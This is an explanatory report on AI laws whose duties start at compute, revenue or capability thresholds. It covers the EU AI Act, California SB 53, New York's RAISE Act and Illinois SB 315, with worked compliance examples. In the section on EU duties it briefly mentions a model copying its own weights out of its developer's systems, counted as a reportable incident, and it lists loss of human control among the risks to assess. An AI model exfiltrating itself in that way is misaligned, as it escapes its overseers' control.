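# Legal Duties Triggered by AI Capability Milestones

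## What is a legal duty triggered by an AI milestone?

A triggered legal duty is an obligation that begins when a condition written into a law is met, regardless of when the law took effect. In laws on artificial intelligence (AI), the condition usually concerns a model or the company that builds it, such as how much computation was used to train the model, what the model can do, how much the company earns, or whether something has gone wrong. The condition is the trigger, and the number or level at which it is met is the threshold.

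The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of work, ranks with the most advanced once the computation used to train it reaches 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the company training it must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks. It must also assess and reduce the model's risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The two weeks start when the company can reasonably foresee reaching the threshold, which can be before the run gets there. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that large runs take planning and that developers set aside the computing resources in advance. A model trained with a tenth of the threshold amount brings none of these extra duties unless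 the Commission makes a separate decision about it.

Other duties in the same Act have fixed dates. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has had to meet the Act's duties for such models since 2 August 2025, and companies whose models were already on sale have until 2 August 2027. The 10^25 duties have no date known in advance, because each company becomes subject to them when its own training run reaches that scale. A company that never trains at that scale may never become subject to them.

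### Compute, capability evaluations and safety frameworks

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little as the model processes text, images or other data. These adjustments require vast numbers of multiplications and additions on numbers with decimal points, so compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 of them, while ten thousand such chips running continuously would need under twelve days. Which operations count toward the total depends on the law. New York's RAISE Act, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains, requires a developer to add the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes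 to that of the original run.

Compute is an input that gives only a rough indication of what a model can do, while a capability evaluation tests this directly under a stated procedure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first company policies built on such tests, described the options in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The ideal test of whether a model could coach an untrained person through making a biological weapon would give one group of novices basic equipment and the model, give another group the same equipment without the model, and compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can ask participants to do comparable laboratory work with a harmless substitute, or put a human expert in the model's place and turn the transcripts into quick automated questions. Most tests in use when Karnofsky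 wrote were even simpler, little more than exam questions in chemistry or biology.

A model that fails an easy test of this kind would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but passing doesn't show that it would make a good one. Even failure is limited evidence, because better prompting, more tools or further training may bring out an ability that the testers missed.

A safety framework is a developer's written plan that names the capabilities that would worry the developer, the tests for them, and the safeguards it will add when a model gets close. OpenAI's 2024 framework graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. After accounting for safeguards, OpenAI could release only models rated "medium" or below and further develop only those rated "high" or below. Frameworks like this began as private promises, and some statutes now require them. According to Mayer Brown (2025),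 California's SB 53 requires certain developers to publish a framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Whether the statute covers a developer depends on compute and, for the heavier duties, revenue. Any capability triggers are in the framework that the developer writes.

### The six parts of a trigger

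Every trigger has six parts: the quantity it depends on, the level that quantity must reach, who measures it, who decides whether it has reached that level, the duty that follows, and the procedure for revising or lifting the trigger. If a law leaves out one of these parts, someone still has to supply it, most likely the regulated company.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls a threshold a "simple decision rule", under which anyone who exceeds a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. The report concedes that the rule is crude, because most risks rise smoothly and a threshold cuts them at one point. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, find this less troubling. They point out that governments set speed limits even though a limit of 65 miles per hour is no more principled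 than one of 66.

For compute, the developer normally both calculates the total and makes the first judgment about whether it triggers a duty, which are separate tasks. This is convenient but a little risky. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy may fail when companies alone determine whether it covers them, and they cite earlier AI policy in New York, which resulted in "widespread null compliance". An outsider who sees no filing cannot tell whether the company is out of scope or ignoring the law.

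Some triggers are automatic. Under the EU's 10^25 rule, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to belong in the class, though the company can try to show that it does not. The Commission can also designate a particular model as belonging there by formal decision. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* lists some of the criteria for designation, including the number of parameters and the size of the data set. An automatic trigger is easy to administer and lets companies plan, but it catches the wrong models once the threshold is out of date. A trigger that requires a decision can take account of evidence that no formula anticipated. However, it has no effect until an authority acts, and that authority needs enough staff and the will to decide.

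Triggers also differ in whether they bring a company under a law or add to the duties of a company already covered. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose, which brings its provider within the rules, if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or certain kinds of image or video. Above 10^25 operations, the provider has additional duties. In California, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), training a model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a "frontier developer", and annual revenue above $500 million makes that developer a "large" one, with additional obligations. If a coverage trigger misses a dangerous model, its developer owes nothing under the law, whereas a developer missed by an escalation trigger still has the basic duties.

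The duty can range from notifying a regulator to halting development. It has to fit when the quantity becomes known. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a developer who learns only after release that its model is subject to rules about training data, when it is too late to govern the data differently.

Drafters most easily forget to provide for revision. Arnold and Bernardo observe that SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed, had no mechanism for updating its thresholds except to adjust for inflation. They expect any fixed number to become obsolete, possibly covering large models that turn out to be harmless while missing small ones that are dangerous. Their remedies include reviews at predictable intervals and a purpose clause that defines how far the updating agency may go. They also propose case-by-case exemptions, for instance for a model that has been in use for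 months without adding to the risk in question, or one that has fallen out of use. California's enacted law takes a cautious approach, in which the state's Department of Technology recommends each year whether to change the definitions and the legislature must make any changes.

### What a law can measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds for AI models into four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of building the model, the model itself or its impact. A trigger can also be an event, such as an accident or an official finding of risk, and may then involve no number. The examples below from outside AI are theirs.

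| The trigger rests on | Example in AI | Example outside AI | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 operations in the EU | US air-pollution permits for plants that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Before training, as an estimate |
| Measured capability | Performance on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After development |
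| Developer size | Revenue above $500 million in California and New York | Partial exemption from US workplace-injury records for firms with ten or fewer employees | Before training, from the accounts |
| Number of users | 10,000 registered business users, one of the EU's criteria for designation | EU platform rules that start at 45 million monthly users | After release |
| Incident or finding of risk | A critical safety incident that a developer must report | Reports of aircraft incidents to US safety investigators | After the event or the finding |

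They advise starting from the purpose of the rule. Headcount or revenue suits a rule meant to spare start-ups, evaluation results suit one meant to prevent the misuse of a dangerous skill, and the number of users suits one meant to watch over products on which much of society depends. The choice also depends on when the quantity becomes known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether an outsider can check it. Arnold and Bernardo propose further tests, including how closely the quantity tracks the risk and how easily a company can game it.

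The measures most closely tied to harm tend to be the hardest to use. Compute is a proxy for capability, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls an "imperfect proxy" for risk. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but evaluation results come later and specialists dispute them. The effects on society come last. For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues accept compute at most as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and Arnold and Bernardo want to pair it with capability evaluations.

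Bommasani and colleagues think developer size is generally undesirable as a trigger. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to show that a small organisation can build an influential model, and they note that a size threshold may catch a large firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A few months later, California's legislature nevertheless included a revenue threshold in SB 53, but only in combination with a compute threshold. This avoids catching large firms that are only experimenting, but a developer with a powerful model and modest revenue stays in the lower band of duties.

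### Where the idea came from

The best-known statement of the principle comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper with 25 authors that *Science* published in May 2024. Experts disagreed about how fast AI would advance, and a government that waited for agreement might act too late. The paper therefore called for "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones", with strict requirements that take effect if progress is fast and relax if it slows. People who disagree about the pace of AI can support the same law, since each side expects it to impose the requirements that the facts will warrant.

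The paper recommends that governments be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict what those systems may do on their own, require security that could withstand state-backed hackers, and halt work until protections are adequate. It is much less specific about the other parts of a trigger. It names worrying abilities, such as self-replication and breaking into computer systems, but gives no levels, and it does not spell out how requirements would relax. A trigger set at a fixed level partly addresses this, because stricter duties never start if the capability never arrives, but duties that have already started end only if the law provides for it. The paper also acknowledges that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so it recommends large safety margins and puts the burden of proof on developers.

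Until regulation was complete, they wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, which Karnofsky worked out in detail. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or development if they are not ready. In his example, the capability that triggers the commitment, called a tripwire, is advising a malicious person without deep expertise well enough to give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably defeat attempts to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. Karnofsky suggested acting on early signs of the capability, to allow for weaknesses in the tests.

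He also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient because companies race for commercial opportunities. Early commitments could include an escape clause in case a less careful rival was about to overtake the company. In the long run he wanted regulation, and he thought practices might be mature enough for it in about two years.

Anthropic, the AI company whose policy was one of Karnofsky's models, has since tested the idea. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the company's old policy as pairing capability levels with required safeguards and including a commitment to pause. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards for some models because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of their helping with weapons was low. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, wrote that more than nine months of further work,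 including a randomized trial, had produced no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He called it a mistake to have imagined a single "risk line". Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that a rigid promise can bind a company to the wrong measure. That is a fair point about promises made in ignorance. But a single company measured the capability, decided what the result meant and then revised the trigger, and a law can give those three jobs to different people.

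Bengio and colleagues' idea began as a proposal, and Karnofsky's began as voluntary promises that companies could rewrite. Some triggers have been law in the EU since August 2025. According to Tam's *United States* (2026), others have been law in California since January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027.

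## What does the EU AI Act switch on, and when?

The EU AI Act imposes duties on the providers of all general-purpose AI models, and further duties if the model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risk means a danger, specific to the most capable models, of large-scale harm, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges.

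The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It appears not to have changed the procedure for classifying models, since the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 52*, which flags amendments, shows none.

### How a model enters the class

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The definition compares a model with its contemporaries and includes no test score or list of dangerous skills, so a model that meets it on release might fail it if it were released two years later. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that this standard will change as models improve. The guidelines do not bind providers or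 the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Under Article 51, a model can enter the class in two ways. It belongs if suitable technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the EU's scientific panel, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

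The Commission had not yet specified the tools for measuring capability when it issued its guidelines. In the meantime, the presumption in Article 51(2), set at 10^25 training operations, substitutes for them. It applies only to general-purpose models, so a weather model trained with three times that many operations would trigger no duties under these rules if it could only forecast the weather.

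A model can meet the definition without triggering the presumption. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model that matched the best available. The model would have high-impact capabilities by definition, and the Commission holds that the extra duties apply from the moment a model has them. The Commission also holds that, for now, a provider has to notify it only when the model's compute crosses 10^25 operations or when the model results from a sufficiently large modification of one already in the class. So the developer would owe the extra duties without having to notify the Commission. In practice, the Commission would have to find the model and designate it.

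Annex XIII sets out seven criteria for designation:

- the number of parameters, or weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, taking account of the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
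- reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end users

Market reach is the only criterion in the annex with a numerical threshold. The law presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex does not weight the criteria, which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. It could designate a cheaply trained model with unusual skill in biology, or a less capable one that thousands of businesses depend on.

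### Counting the operations

Under the Commission's general rule, a provider counts all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, from pre-training (the long initial run in which a model learns from a large body of data) through fine-tuning. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (artificial training examples), unless those data are publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. A provider that starts from an existing model's weights, or merges several models, adds the compute used to produce those weights.

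A provider may leave out the compute used for safety tests and other diagnostics, for experiments whose results it discards, and for research that only teaches its staff better methods. It may also leave out the compute for auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training. When a developer uses distillation, which trains a model to imitate a "parent" model, the parent's compute does not count either. This exclusion is generous because distillation can pass on much of the parent's ability.

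The guidelines offer two ways to estimate the total. The hardware method uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is their peak speed in operations per second and U is the average share of that speed they achieve. For many large language models there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) processed in training. Providers may choose any method as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 could therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold, and still have estimated properly.

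### From notification to reassessment

Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission expects providers to estimate their total training compute before pre-training starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two weeks begin. If not, the provider has to keep tracking its compute for as long as it develops the model, including after release. For example, a provider that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 and later adds 2 × 10^24 of its own fine-tuning crosses the threshold after release.

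The notification states the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the provider arrived at it. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that its model is an exception, and the guidelines describe two forms this can take.

The more promising route is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and so will not match the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to include anything else that bears on capability, such as the model's size, its training data and techniques, and the tools it will use. The arguments have to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission also takes into account how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point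 operations, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 starts from a better position than one at 5 × 10^25.

The provider can also concede that the model is highly capable but argue that its particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. This argument looks very hard to win. The Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk they address. The guidelines give no example of a characteristic that would be enough.

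The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A provider that follows the guidelines notifies before training, so it has to rely on forecasts to argue that its model won't pose systemic risk. But the definition of systemic risk depends on the capabilities of the most advanced models, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same until someone revises it. As the best models pull further ahead, more models just above the threshold should have a respectable case.

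The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments. Before a rejection, the provider sees a draft decision, has access to its file and can respond. Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline to answer, and submitting arguments doesn't suspend the extra duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model first met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. Even after an acceptance, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

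No successful rebuttal appears in the Commission's guidelines or in its August 2026 account of enforcement. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish the arguments it accepts. The article does require the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models in the class, subject to trade secrets, but the Commission does not appear to have done so. Until it does, outsiders cannot easily tell which models have entered or left the class.

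If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the extra duties start when it informs the provider. If it designates a model because the provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may also be fined. Backdating the duties prevents providers from postponing them by failing to report a model.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again six months later. A provider whose model was classified through the presumption can contest the classification with its notification, but Article 52 provides no later opportunity, even if newer models have since far surpassed that model.

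### The duties on each side of the threshold

Article 53 contains the basic duties, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 adds the duties for models with systemic risk. Crossing the systemic-risk threshold also removes the exemptions for open-source models.

| Duty | General-purpose model | The same model under a free and open-source licence | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
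|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
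| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Secure the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption applies only if the provider publishes the weights, together with information on the model's architecture and use, and lets anyone use, change and pass on the model without payment. A licence that bars commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, does not qualify.

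Article 55 (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55*) requires the provider's evaluations to follow standardised, state-of-the-art methods and include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of risks to address covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, loss of human control over models, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

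Incident reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including when a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. It also counts malfunctions that lead directly or indirectly to harms listed elsewhere in the Act, such as death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

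The Act leaves the detail of these duties to a code of practice, a set of measures that providers can adopt voluntarily to demonstrate compliance. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission. Those that have not signed must show compliance in other ways, such as by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and model access. The code is a stopgap until the EU adopts technical standards. A provider that meets those standards will be legally presumed to comply with the duties they cover.

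These duties last throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission dates from the start of the large pre-training run. Providers of models already on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as development of the same model, so a provider could apparently keep updating an old model without losing the extra time, even if the updates made it much more capable.

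### A worked example

Suppose a developer, Firm A, plans a language model with 400 billion parameters and 12.5 trillion training tokens. The Commission's shortcut gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations.

Firm A settles on this plan on 1 February 2027 and intends to sell the model in the EU. It has to notify the Commission by 15 February, reporting training compute of 3.0 × 10^25 floating-point operations and explaining the calculation. If it thinks the model will fall well short of the best available, it sends supporting arguments and forecasts with the notification.

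Training starts on 1 March on 10,000 chips. The Commission's examples use a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations a second for Nvidia's H100 chip and assume that the chip achieves half of this. At that rate, the run passes 10^25 operations around 24 March, more than five weeks after the notification deadline, and ends around 10 May, after about 70 days. Firm A releases the model in the EU on 1 July. By then it must meet all the duties in the table's last column, and it should have been assessing the model's risks since training began. A later section covers the harder question of whether such duties bind a developer that never releases its model.

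On 1 September, Firm B decides to train Firm A's model further on its own data. The Commission does not want every small adjustment to create a new provider, so under its guidelines Firm B becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. Firm A's model took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is 10^25.

If Firm B does not know Firm A's total and cannot estimate it, the guidelines let it use one third of the threshold for the class instead. Firm A's model is in the class, so Firm B would use one third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model outside the class, it would use one third of 10^23.

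| Compute Firm B adds | Share of Firm A's total | Is Firm B a provider if it knows the total? | Is Firm B a provider if it cannot know or estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | 7% | No | No |
| 5 × 10^24 | 17% | No | Yes |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the same modification has opposite legal results depending on what Firm B knows, so Firm B has good reason to ask Firm A for its figure. The answer may not settle the matter, because Firm A's estimate of 3 × 10^25 may be wrong by up to 30 percent, so the true one-third line could be anywhere between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25.

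Suppose Firm B adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Because the original model belongs to the class, the law presumes that the modified one does too. Firm B must notify the Commission by 15 September, two weeks after it settled its plan. Like Firm A, it can argue against classification. It owes all the Article 55 duties for the modified model, but its basic duties are lighter, because its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it. Firm A remains responsible for its original model.

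If Firm B adds only 2 × 10^24 operations, it has no duties as a provider of the model, though it may have duties for a product it builds with the model. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risks. This implies that Firm A should consider smaller modifications in its risk assessment.

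This assumes that Firm B acts independently. If Firm B works on Firm A's behalf, its compute counts toward Firm A's total and Firm A remains the only provider. The Commission decides who made a modification case by case, and control over the weights may matter a great deal. A customer that fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service never holds the weights, which weakens the case for treating the customer as the modifier.

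Because the one-third rule is relative, it gives surprising results at other scales. If the original model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a company that added 5 × 10^24 would take on the full duties, although its addition was only half the threshold for the class. If the original took 3 × 10^26, a company could add 9 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, yet anyone who trained a new general-purpose model with that amount would be well above that threshold. The Commission chose a relative rule because processing the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. This is sensible, but it assumes that developers use extra compute mainly to process extra data. The Commission calls the rule an indicative criterion and expects few modifications to meet it at present.

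A modification can also push a model into the class. If the original used 8 × 10^24 operations and Firm B added 3 × 10^24, Firm B would pass the one-third line and become a provider. The rule on inherited weights suggests that Firm B should count both amounts, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. It would have to notify the Commission, although neither company had reached the threshold on its own.

### Powers and fines

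The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and from that date the Commission could classify and designate models. A provider already training a model above the threshold in August 2025 was supposed to notify the Commission within two weeks. But the Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, so until then it could not fine a provider that failed to notify. It can now penalise providers that are still failing to comply.

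Articles 91 to 94 describe what the Commission can do, acting through the AI Office:

- **Article 91** covers requests for documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The AI Office sent the first ones in late August 2026.
- **Article 92** allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
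- **Article 93** allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.
- **Article 94** gives providers procedural rights in these cases, including a right to be heard.

The AI Office intends to use these powers sparingly. The European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses with providers how they assess and reduce risks. It held such talks throughout the year before enforcement began and plans to use its formal powers where talks are not enough. The AI Office can also learn of problems from others. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Commission if they think the model's provider has broken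 the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to supply information or supplies misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

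The 3 percent and €15 million limits are equal at an annual turnover of €500 million. A firm with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. For a firm with a turnover of €40 million, 3 percent would be only €1.2 million, so the €15 million limit applies, which is more than a third of its turnover. Article 101 doesn't lower the maximum for small companies, but the Commission has to keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under a code of practice.

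Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

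## What do US state laws and other national laws switch on?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws whose duties depend on training compute. All three set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and none lets officials designate a dangerous model as covered if it falls below that threshold. Congress has passed no comparable law, though Tam reports several bipartisan proposals.

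### Where the 10^26 threshold came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into US policy in October 2023. It required companies training general models above that threshold to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

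By then California had tried to enact a stricter law with the same threshold. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

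Newsom then convened the working group that produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues. SB 53 followed, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Both bills have the same compute threshold.

His objection applies to the new law as well. SB 53 covers only foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It would not cover a model trained only to design proteins, however large, and the legislature did not adopt the executive order's lower threshold for biology. Because the duties are lighter, covering a harmless model by mistake imposes little burden, but they don't help with a dangerous model that the threshold misses. The legislature acknowledged in its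 findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

### California's double trigger

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a "frontier developer" at 10^26 operations and for a "large" one at $500 million in revenue. Compute that the company intends to use counts, so it becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run rather than when its total passes the threshold. Revenue means gross revenue from all sources, not only AI, for the previous calendar year. It includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

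Compute alone triggers fairly light duties. When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a short transparency report with details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or silence or punish employees who work on such risks and raise concerns about them.

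A large developer, one with revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights, and manages risks from its own use of its models. The developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

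Suppose Firm C and Firm D each train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and release it in California on 1 March 2027. In 2026 Firm C had revenue of $450 million and Firm D had $550 million.

| In California | Firm C | Firm D |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
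| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Give those employees an anonymous internal channel | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for failing to report an incident | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million |

In the last row, Firm C would break the law by hiding an incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for this because its section on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers. The Attorney General would have to rely on some other law. New York and Illinois wrote their penalty sections the same way. A company with a powerful model but modest revenue therefore has little reason to fear breaking even the lighter duties.

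The revenue test is also based on the previous calendar year. If Firm C's revenue jumped to $3 billion during 2027, it would stay in the lower tier until 1 January 2028, whatever it released in the meantime. But if a company with revenue of $10 billion bought Firm C in June 2027, the combined revenue for 2026 would seem to make Firm C large at once, even if its model and staff stayed the same.

It is unclear under SB 53 whether a company that fine-tunes another firm's model must count the compute used to train the original. Like New York's law, SB 53 adds later fine-tuning to the compute of the original run, so on a literal reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tuned Firm D's model might have to count all 1.5 × 10^26 operations. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the start-up's own compute counts.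 The EU's one-third rule settles this kind of case, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

California's Department of Technology reviews these definitions each year but can only recommend changes. This review replaced a stronger power in an earlier draft of SB 53, which would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a separate analysis for the California Assembly. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it has to favour definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. A listed company's revenue meets both criteria well, but outsiders can usually only estimate compute. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

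### What New York and Illinois added

National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, defined covered developers by the cost of their compute, and that lawmakers had already agreed to replace this test with the $500 million revenue threshold. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

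The New York Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, but adds a requirement that comes close to a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the company must renew it every two years. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the statement but does not judge whether the model is safe. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing.

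The office must also publish a list of the companies that have filed. This partly addresses the "null compliance" problem that Bommasani and colleagues described, since anyone can notice that a well-known developer is missing and ask why. But the list covers only large developers and would not reveal a company in Firm C's position.

New York's office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so duties could grow without a new statute. This power does not appear to extend to the thresholds. The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research, and it lacks California's whistleblower protections, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* points out.

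Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The main difference, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed law, the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. If Firm C's revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would become large on 1 January 2029 and the audit duty would start on 1 April that year.

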